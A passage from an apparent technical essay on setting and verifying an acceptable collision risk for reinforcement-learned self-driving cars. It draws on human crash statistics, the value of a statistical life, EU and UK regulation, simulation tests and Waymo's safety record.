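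The noise in the return of a whole trip also stays the same, since the shaping adds up to a constant. Shaping helps algorithms that learn from step-by-step predictions, and how much it helps depends on the quality of the estimate. An estimate learned only from crashes would be limited by the same shortage of crashes. One based on near misses or on the physics of braking can use far more data, but someone has to establish how often a near miss turns into a collision.

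## Which risk level to write down and who decides it

A training weight that rises towards a true weight is useful only if somebody has chosen the true weight. The intersection examples used a tolerance of one collision per 100,000 km because it is a round number. The designer of a real car could base the number on the record of human drivers, the prices that governments put on lives, the law or public opinion. These sources can give figures that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

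### The record of human drivers

Knox and colleagues compared the published reward functions with three groups of American drivers: those aged 50 to 60, who drive the furthest between crashes of any age group; those aged 16 and 17, who drive the shortest distance; and drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. To estimate the drunk teenagers' crash rate, the team multiplied the ordinary rate for their age by 37, an earlier estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 (the usual American legal limit) or more. The team's rounded comparisons imply that drunk teenagers have a police-reported crash about every 2,000 km, and sober ones about every 75,000 km.

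American law forbids the first kind of driving and permits the second. If the law reflects what society will accept, the tolerance lies between the two figures. Knox and colleagues call these "very rough bounds", and there are several reasons to agree.

The lower figure is probably far too lenient. The multiplier of 37 covers everyone above the legal limit of 0.08, including very drunk drivers, and the added risk at the limit itself is smaller. Drunk driving is also easy to avoid, since the driver can wait or call a taxi, so a society might forbid it even if the risk were modest.

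The upper figure has the opposite problem, because people accept teenage driving for reasons that have little to do with its risk. People have to drive as beginners to become experienced, and each teenager is a beginner only for a while. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, also notes that many young drivers hold graduated licences, which restrict them while they learn. These reasons would not apply to a fleet of self-driving cars that crashed as often as teenagers, with no restrictions and no prospect of improving.

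The age data come from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries and Deaths* (2017), which combines crash records from 2014 and 2015 with a survey of how far people drive. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest rates of crashes and of injuries to themselves and others, but drivers aged 80 and over had the highest rate of driver deaths. The choice of measure can therefore change which group looks most dangerous.

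The GIGAFLOW team cited one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers as a whole. National totals usually count a crash once, however many vehicles it involves. If every crash involved two vehicles, each driver would be in one about every 415,000 km, which is the fairer comparison for a car penalized for every collision it is in. The team also cited one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco, which is 33 times the national rate. City traffic explains some of that gap, and a broader definition of a crash probably explains much of the rest.

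Injury and death counts depend less on what people report. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2017* (2019) gives 85 people injured per 100 million miles, or one per 1.9 million km, and 1,219 people injured and 16.48 killed per 100,000 licensed drivers. There are therefore 74 people injured for each death, which implies about one death per 140 million km. Combined with the national crash figure, this implies about one death for every 170 police-reported crashes.

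A tolerance copied from human drivers also goes out of date. Tefft (2012), in *Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths in Relation to Driver Age*, found that American deaths per mile fell by 26% between 1995 and 2010, and injuries per mile by 42%. A designer who still used the 1995 death rate in 2010 would have accepted about a third more deaths per mile than human drivers caused. Updating the number would not break Knox and colleagues' rule that the true reward should stay fixed as the policy changes, because the update reflects a change in society's standard, not in the policy.

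### A price for a life and a price for a trip

A designer who uses human crash rates adopts whatever balance people have struck between risk and convenience. The designer could instead work out the balance directly. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring reward in money and adding up the gains and losses of a drive for everyone it affects. No further weights would be needed, because all outcomes would be in the same unit.

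The largest item is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in risk, scaled up to one death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the group would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; this version effective since March 2026) prescribes $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Knox and colleagues quoted the 2020 figure, $11.6 million.

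There is about one death per 170 police-reported crashes, so deaths account for about $84,000 of the cost of an average crash. Suppose that injuries, damage and delay double this to about $170,000. If a 10 km trip is worth $5 more than staying at home, after subtracting energy, wear and the passenger's time, it is worthwhile when the chance of a crash is below 5/170,000, or one in 34,000. This gives a tolerance of one crash per 340,000 km, which is stricter than the teenagers' record but more lenient than the average driver's.

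The result depends heavily on why people travel. If the same trip were worth $20, the tolerance would be 85,000 km, close to the teenagers' rate. If it were worth $1, the tolerance would be 1.7 million km, and the average American driver would not be safe enough to make it.

The tolerance also depends on the value assigned to a life, which is disputed. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million and told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. If the whole cost of a crash varied in the same proportion, the tolerance in the $5 example would range from about 190,000 to 480,000 km. That range is wide, but narrower than the gap in crash risk between drunk and sober teenage drivers.

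The tolerance depends much more on whose costs the designer counts. The €1,000 collision penalty for Pathare and colleagues' truck covered only the owner's costs and gave a tolerance of about 300 km per collision. A penalty of €150,000, which is closer to the cost to everyone, would have given about 45,000 km. A tolerance based on money is defensible only if the designer also counts the costs to people who do not own the truck.

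A designer can also use prices to settle smaller choices. In the earlier comparison of two settings of a trained car, the slower one took 230 extra hours of driving for each collision it avoided. The US Department of Transportation publishes values for travel time. At an assumed $20 an hour, each avoided collision costs $4,600 in extra driving time. That is far less than a crash cost of $170,000, so the slower setting is clearly better.

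### What the law requires in late 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

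At an average speed of 50 km/h, one death in 10 million hours is one death per 500 million km. That is three and a half times the distance driven per death on American roads in 2017. If the self-driving car's crashes were as deadly as American ones, it would have about one police-reported crash per 3 million km.

The conversion depends on speed. The criterion allows one death per 200 million km at 20 km/h and one per billion km at 100 km/h, so it allows a slow shuttle five times as many deaths per kilometre as a fast car. Hours spent waiting in traffic also count as operation, so a vehicle that waits a lot can meet the criterion more easily without being any safer when it moves.

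The regulation also sets standards for particular situations. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The law thus allows for some collisions with hidden pedestrians but gives no rate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated parking, and did not change the suggested criterion.

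Great Britain has chosen a standard in words. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the minimum at "equivalent to" a careful and competent driver. It describes that driver through ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

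The department considered a numerical target but left it out. It expects too little driving in Britain in the next few years to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. It also points out that risk varies between types of road, that some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and that collision statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These objections are about measuring risk against a number, so they do not show that a designer can train a car without choosing one.

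The British standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The draft does not give the facts needed to work out how much stricter. At the American crash rate, if such drivers covered 10% of the distance and caused 30% of the crashes, the others would have one crash per 1.1 million km. If the impaired drivers caused half of the crashes, the figure would be 1.5 million km.

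The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), so the draft is not yet a settled standard. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a government letter, reports that the full framework should follow by late 2027.

The United Nations has taken a similar approach. In June 2026, its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require an automated system to drive at least as safely as a careful, competent person would. The rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of one numerical threshold, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained of the January draft.

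Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date of about a month after adoption, while the British department, writing a week before the vote, expected early 2027. The dates may refer to different texts, since the forum's experts had prepared both a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

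The table compares the sources that give a numerical risk level. The last column gives the collision penalty each level would require in the intersection reward, where Isele and colleagues used a penalty of 10.

| Source | Kilometres per collision | Intersection penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 | 2,000 | 180,000 |
| Sober drivers aged 16 and 17 | 75,000 | 6.8 million |
| $5 trip of 10 km, $170,000 crash | 340,000 | 31 million |
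| Average American driver | 415,000 to 829,000 | 37 to 75 million |
| EU criterion at 50 km/h | 3 million | 270 million |

### What the public asks for

Two simple numerical standards came up during the British government's work on the principles: a percentage reduction in collisions, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of human drivers. The first is easy to convert into a collision rate. Half as many collisions as the average American driver would be one per 1.7 million km, and 90% fewer would be one per 8.3 million km.

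Most people express their expectations of driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, as participants did in six public workshops that the department commissioned in three places. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. Support for the "careful and competent" standard was moderate, and it grew when participants understood that the standard is higher than average driving. Answers to a survey that asks whether self-driving cars should be "as safe as humans" may therefore depend on which humans the respondents have in mind.

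Formal consultations show more disagreement. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on which standard to use. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

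The 56% is not an estimate of public opinion, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and many who do have a commercial interest. The workshops show how some members of the public reason, but six workshops are too few to measure how common each view is. The department also cites a survey by DG Cities, which found that a standard above "careful and competent" could considerably increase support for the vehicles, although safety was not a priority for many respondents. This evidence suggests that matching the average driver would disappoint many people, but it does not show how much safer the cars would have to be.

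### A scrape and a death

The figures in the table ignore differences in severity between collisions. These matter most when a car has to choose between a minor collision and a small risk of a serious one. Suppose a car can brake hard and certainly be bumped from behind, at a cost of $5,000, or carry on with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. At $14.2 million per death, carrying on has an expected cost of $14,200, so braking is better. But if the reward gives every collision the same penalty, braking has 1,000 times the expected penalty of carrying on, and the car learns not to brake.

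The flaw also affects comparisons between fleets. Two fleets could both have one collision per 829,000 km, but if one in 100 of the first fleet's collisions is fatal and one in 1,000 of the second's, the first causes ten times as many deaths per km.

Knox and colleagues suggest dividing the penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car itself. A designer who does this needs a way to weigh the parts against each other, and the most obvious is to put a money value on each. Penalties that rise with impact speed, as in *LeTS-Drive*, are a partial substitute, because a faster collision usually does more harm. But harm also depends on what collides, so a slow truck can still kill a cyclist and a fast collision with a plastic barrier may hurt nobody.

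Who gets hurt matters, as well as how badly. Passengers choose the trip and benefit from it, while pedestrians only bear its risk. According to the AAA Foundation's *Teen Driver Crashes 1994-2013* (2017), nearly a third of the people who died in crashes involving American drivers aged 15 to 17 between 1998 and 2007 were outside the teenager's vehicle. Letting teenagers drive is partly a decision to put other people at risk.

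A total death rate can hide a change in who bears the risk. Suppose human driving in a city kills 70 people inside vehicles and 30 outside them, and self-driving cars would kill 20 inside and 40 outside. Total deaths would fall by 40%, while deaths outside vehicles would rise by a third. The change would meet a tolerance stated as a single death rate, but it would violate the draft British principles, which rule out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. The EU regulation similarly forbids treating lives outside the vehicle as less important than those inside.

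A designer can follow such rules by adding a limit for each group to the single penalty, so that the car cannot make one group safer by putting another at greater risk.

Some people would give a child's life more weight than an adult's. In 2024 the American consumer safety agency valued the lives of under-18s at twice those of adults, but it withdrew the policy in February 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026) reports. The EU regulation forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, but it also calls for the car to take people's vulnerability into account. The car can do both by predicting that a cyclist will be hurt more badly than a driver in the same collision, while giving the same penalty for either death.

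### The alternative to the trip

The indifference formula compares driving with staying parked. A passenger who cannot get a robot taxi will often drive or take an ordinary taxi instead, and the EU regulation accordingly uses the manually driven vehicle as its baseline. For most trips, this baseline is stricter for the robot than the parked car is, even though human drivers crash and parked cars do not.

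With a crash cost of $170,000 and one crash per 829,000 km, human driving has an expected crash cost of about 20 cents per kilometre. Suppose a robot taxi also lets the passenger read on the way, a benefit worth 10 cents per kilometre. Replacing the human-driven trip is then worthwhile as long as the robot's crash cost stays below 30 cents per kilometre, a tolerance of about one collision per 560,000 km. When the alternative was staying at home, the same trip had a benefit of 50 cents per kilometre and a tolerance of one collision per 340,000 km. A passenger who has another way to travel loses less if the robot stays parked, so the robot must be safer to be worth using.

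This reverses when the human alternative is dangerous enough. A drunk teenager who crashes every 2,000 km has an expected crash cost of $85 per kilometre, and nearly any robot that can drive would be an improvement. A robot that replaces a bus or train would need a much better record, because those journeys are usually safer than driving.

The 560,000 km figure also shows a conflict between the economic calculation and the law. A self-driving car that crashed nearly one and a half times as often as human drivers would still be worth having by the calculation above, because passengers value the time to read. Under the EU definition, the same car poses an unreasonable risk. Passenger convenience cannot legally make up for added danger to others, and that seems the better rule for harm to people who did not choose the trip.

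Neither baseline allows for extra travel. If self-driving cars crash half as often per kilometre but people travel more than twice as far, the number of crashes rises. The second aim of the British Act, that roads be safer than they would otherwise be, covers this case. A reward function can't account for it because it scores one drive at a time and the car has no control over how many people decide to travel.

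In training, the parked car is still the practical reference point, because a car at a junction can go, wait or stop but cannot hand its passenger over to a human driver. The designer can choose the number of kilometres per collision by comparison with human drivers, then convert that number into a penalty using the parked car as the baseline.

The British department expects that a standard above careful and competent would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. If human drivers in some area have 100 crashes a year and today's self-driving cars would have 50, each year of delay means 50 extra crashes. This argument against waiting is sound if the cars are as safe as their makers claim and keep improving once they are on the road, but weak if nobody can confirm the claim or if early crashes turn the public against the technology.

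### One number or several

One reason to write down a single number is that a team that doesn't choose one still gets a tolerance from its weights, which in the audit was one collision per kilometre or worse. An explicit number also lets outsiders object to it and regulators compare companies. It can help without being exactly right, because a designer who can't decide between 340,000 km and 3 million km per collision can still rule out 0.11 km.

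However, a single rate hides the severity and distribution of harm, as the examples show, and it encourages a company to improve its average by driving on easy roads. A fleet that drives only on motorways could meet a national average while being less safe than human drivers on motorways. Under the EU and UN rules, a system is therefore judged only in the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, and the draft British principles call for comparisons with drivers in similar places. A number with many digits can also look more precise than the crash cost and trip value behind it justify.

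These objections are reasons to use several numbers rather than none. A designer could state a penalty in money for each kind of harm, a maximum death rate for each type of road, and a separate limit for people outside the vehicle. Setting several numbers takes more work than setting one, and they may conflict. Any such conflict reflects a real one between groups of people, which using a single figure would have settled without anyone noticing.

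The parties who would have to agree on a risk tolerance want different things. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with an interest. A lenient tolerance benefits a passenger in a hurry but not a cyclist on the same road. A company that pays only part of the cost of a crash will tend to choose too small a penalty, as the truck's €1,000 penalty illustrates.

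Existing law divides the decision about how much risk is acceptable. In the EU, the manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, and an approval authority decides whether the evidence is satisfactory. In Britain, the Secretary of State sets the standard and must report each year on how the vehicles perform. Neither arrangement covers the reward function, where an engineer chooses the collision penalty and does not have to disclose it.

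There is a good argument for moving part of that choice to a public authority. People outside the car cannot refuse the risk, and no contract with the company protects them, so somebody accountable to them should decide how much risk they bear. The authority would set the acceptable rates of death and injury and the limits for each group. The company would keep the choices that mainly affect its customers, such as how to trade comfort against speed, and would calculate its penalties from the authority's figures. Under the draft British principles, a car should anticipate hazards and adapt to rain, but the developer alone still decides whether a collision should count for 7 million points or 270 million.

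## Whether a trained policy can be shown to meet the stated risk level

The direct way to check whether a finished car meets a stated risk level is to let it drive and count its collisions. This takes hundreds of thousands or millions of kilometres for ordinary collisions, and can take billions for deaths.

### How far a test has to go

Suppose the tolerance is one collision per million km and a car collides at exactly that rate. If its collisions are independent and the rate is constant, the probability that it drives x million km without one is e^(−x), which is about 5% at x = 3. A car that drives 3 million km without a collision has therefore met the tolerance with 95% confidence, meaning that a car at or above the tolerated rate would get that far at most 5% of the time. For any tolerance, the required distance is three times the tolerated average distance per collision, so a tolerance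 of one collision per 100,000 km requires 300,000 km without a collision.

A collision during the test does not settle the matter, but it makes the required distance longer.

| Collisions in the test | Distance needed, as a multiple of the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 |

The tester has to choose the test distance in advance. Extending the test after every collision until the results meet the stated risk level would give an unsafe car several chances to pass.

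The collision-free test also fails many cars that meet the tolerance. A car twice as safe as the tolerance requires has only a 22% chance of finishing its 3 million km without a collision, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a car far safer than the tolerance requires or a much longer test.

Early road tests usually have a safety driver on board, who prevents some of the collisions that would otherwise be counted. California therefore requires companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is any moment when the automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a nervous safety driver lowers the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles per collision, so neither figure measures the policy alone.

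### Deaths are too rare to count

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates the distances using the rates for American human drivers in 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the results in kilometres.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
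| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 443 million | 6.3 million | 2.5 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 14 billion | 201 million | 81 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 18 billion | 259 million | 105 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover the 18 billion km, and roughly 100 people would die in the process. If the car were only 5% better than human drivers, the distance would rise to about 350 billion km.

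Nobody can measure a self-driving car's death rate directly in a test before putting it on sale, so a regulator has to infer it from more frequent outcomes, such as injuries. This assumes a ratio of injuries to deaths, and the ratio for human drivers may not hold for a machine that makes different mistakes.

### What simulation adds

Simulation makes the required distances affordable. At GIGAFLOW's reported cost of under $5 per million km, 3 million km costs less than $15 and 18 billion km less than $100,000. A long enough run can measure a policy's collision rate to any precision, but only in the simulated traffic.

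A policy's measured safety depends heavily on the traffic it is tested in. GIGAFLOW's policy drove over 3 million km between incidents among copies of itself, but about 900 km per at-fault collision in recorded scenes. On the 0-to-100 benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the policy trained on the simple reward scored 59.5 in difficult scenes among self-play cars, 46.7 among rule-based cars and 38.8 among cars that replayed recorded drives. Replayed cars cannot brake for anyone, so the lowest score probably understates how well the policy would drive among people. Pedestrians and cyclists replay recordings in every version of the test, so it does not measure how they would respond to the car.

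The collision rates in these tests are also far above any tolerance a road authority would consider. If each drive covered 91 metres, this policy's collision rate of 0.5% among cars like itself amounts to one collision per 18 km, and its rate of 21.2% among replayed cars amounts to one per 0.4 km. A tolerance of one collision per 100,000 km is about 5,500 times stricter than the better of the two.

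The benchmark's designers chose those scenes for their difficulty, so 18 km is not an estimate for ordinary driving. Converting it to one requires knowing how often such scenes occur on real roads. Suppose a policy crashes in 0.5% of difficult merges and never anywhere else. If a car encounters one such merge every 1,000 km, it crashes once every 200,000 km and meets the 100,000 km standard. If it encounters one every 100 km, it crashes once every 20,000 km and fails. Researchers can estimate the 0.5% in simulation, but they have to observe real roads to learn how often such merges occur.

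The mix of scenes can change which planner scores higher. In traffic made up of rule-based cars, a hand-written planner called PDM scored 63.7 on randomly chosen scenes, ahead of the learned policy's 58.8. On the difficult scenes, PDM scored 24.0 and the learned policy scored 46.7.

Engineers can also replay real crashes with their own system in place of one of the drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests give useful evidence about known dangers, but they leave out crashes that only a machine would cause.

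Simulation is therefore better at rejecting a policy than at approving one. If a car hits something every 18 km in realistic simulated traffic, its policy can be rejected without a road test, but a policy with a perfect record in simulation still needs one.

### The largest record on real roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places, based on police reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

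| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Km per crash, Waymo | Km per crash, humans | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 146 million | 7.5 million | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | about 80 | 5.5 million | 1.0 million | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 2.4 million | 430,000 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The ranges above are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is exact, while Waymo plots its own confidence intervals as error bars. The ranges reflect only chance, not errors in the benchmark, which could matter more. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

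Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its total mileage is slightly below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock say a fleet would need even if it had no deaths.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in a study covering about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

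Waymo's rate is about one police-reportable crash per 1.26 million km, with a 95% range of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 million km. This is ample evidence that it meets a tolerance of one crash per 100,000 km, but the evidence is borderline for a tolerance of one per million km.

The result also depends on what counts as a collision. American rules require Waymo to report any physical contact, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives the total as 797 in six months. Infobae also says the fleet drives two million miles a week, which works out to about one contact per 105,000 km, or a lower rate if the fleet drove further. Many of these contacts are trivial. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. The same fleet could therefore barely meet a tolerance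 of one collision per 100,000 km or beat it more than tenfold, depending on how the designer defines a collision, and the designer has to write that definition down before the test.

Some definitions that look objective are poor. Counting tows, for example, would exaggerate how serious driverless cars' crashes are, because operators tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself even if the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied federal reports from all American operators of driverless cars and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing, against 159 in which the other party did.

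### What the critics dispute

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study, and Jang measured its effect. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human crashes. The share was 44% for driverless crashes with a passenger on board, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. The sample includes operators other than Waymo, and Jang compares the share of crashes that injured somebody, not the number of crashes per kilometre. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reason to doubt that empty seats explain the whole record, but they probably do make the injury figures look better.

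The average human driver is harder to defend as a safety standard because the average includes impaired drivers. Waymo chose this benchmark to measure its cars' effect on today's roads, and says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how far they drive. Other critics cited by Infobae object that Waymo's new, sensor-laden cars are being compared with an ageing fleet of human-driven cars, and that the result may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to an insurance study over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Limiting the comparison to these newer cars changes the result little, but their drivers are still average drivers, including impaired ones.

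The roads differ as well. Waymo stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. The average also combines cities with very different results. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo crashed slightly more often than people did. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing crashes by miles gives a valid comparison only if the places and conditions match too.

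None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the overall result, which Waymo and IIHS reached using different definitions of a crash. But they make the exact percentages doubtful and leave open how the cars would perform elsewhere. IIHS president David Harkey says the federal data system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His researchers had to read crash descriptions by hand, and operators do not have to disclose their mileage.

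The record also pools many software releases. Suppose ten releases had each driven a tenth of the distance. Human drivers would have had about six crashes with serious injuries over each tenth, so if a release had none, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate was at most about half the human rate. Before deploying a new release, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough, not the pooled record.

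The crash record measures the whole system, including the sensors, the maps, the planning software, the remote staff who advise the car and the choice of streets. It does not show what reward function any learned part has, or whether it has one. A low crash rate does not imply a strict penalty for crashing either. The intersection network of Isele and colleagues crashed once in about 200 km on one manoeuvre, although its reward tolerated a crash every 0.11 km.

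### True return beside the collision rate

A developer with access to the reward function can learn more from a test than an outsider can. Knox and colleagues point out that when a collision rate is reported without the true return, readers can't tell whether the reward or the learner is at fault.

In an invented example, a trained policy crosses the intersection in four seconds and crashes once in 100 trips. A hand-written rule takes 15 seconds and crashes once in 10 million trips, or once per 200,000 km. The engineers prefer the rule. The table gives each policy's expected return under two possible collision penalties. A parked car gets −1 under both.

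| Collision penalty | Trained policy | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 9 million | −90,000 | −0.65 |

If the true weight is 10, the trained policy has a higher return than the rule, although nobody wants it on the road. The training worked, and the engineers need to correct the reward. If the true weight is 9 million, the reward reflects what the engineers want, but the trained policy scores far below the rule and below a parked car, so the fault lies in the training.

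Under the proposal by Knox and colleagues, both rows could describe a single project, with 10 as the current training weight and 9 million as the true weight. The trained policy would then do well on the training reward but badly on the true reward, so its training would be unfinished.

Finding out whether a car drives badly because of its reward or its training requires comparing the trained policy with another one. A policy of staying parked is always available, but a hand-written rule or an older policy is a better comparison. If the trained policy scores higher than every known alternative and still drives badly, the problem is more likely to be the reward, though an untried policy might score higher still.

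Reporting the return does not shorten the test. At a penalty of 9 million, a short test will usually miss the rare crashes that dominate the return. In 10,000 crossings, the hand-written rule would almost certainly have no crash and an average return of 0.25, well above its true value of −0.65. A completed crossing under this rule returns 1.25 more than staying parked, so the rule is worth using only if it crashes less than once in 7.2 million crossings. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes 21.6 million crossings, or 432,000 km, without a crash. The rule would probably crash about twice in that distance, so a realistic test would have to be longer.

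Developers should therefore publish separate figures for the number of collisions, the distance driven and the average return without the collision penalty. Anyone can then combine them with the true weight, estimate a range for the result, and redo the calculation if an authority later changes the penalty.
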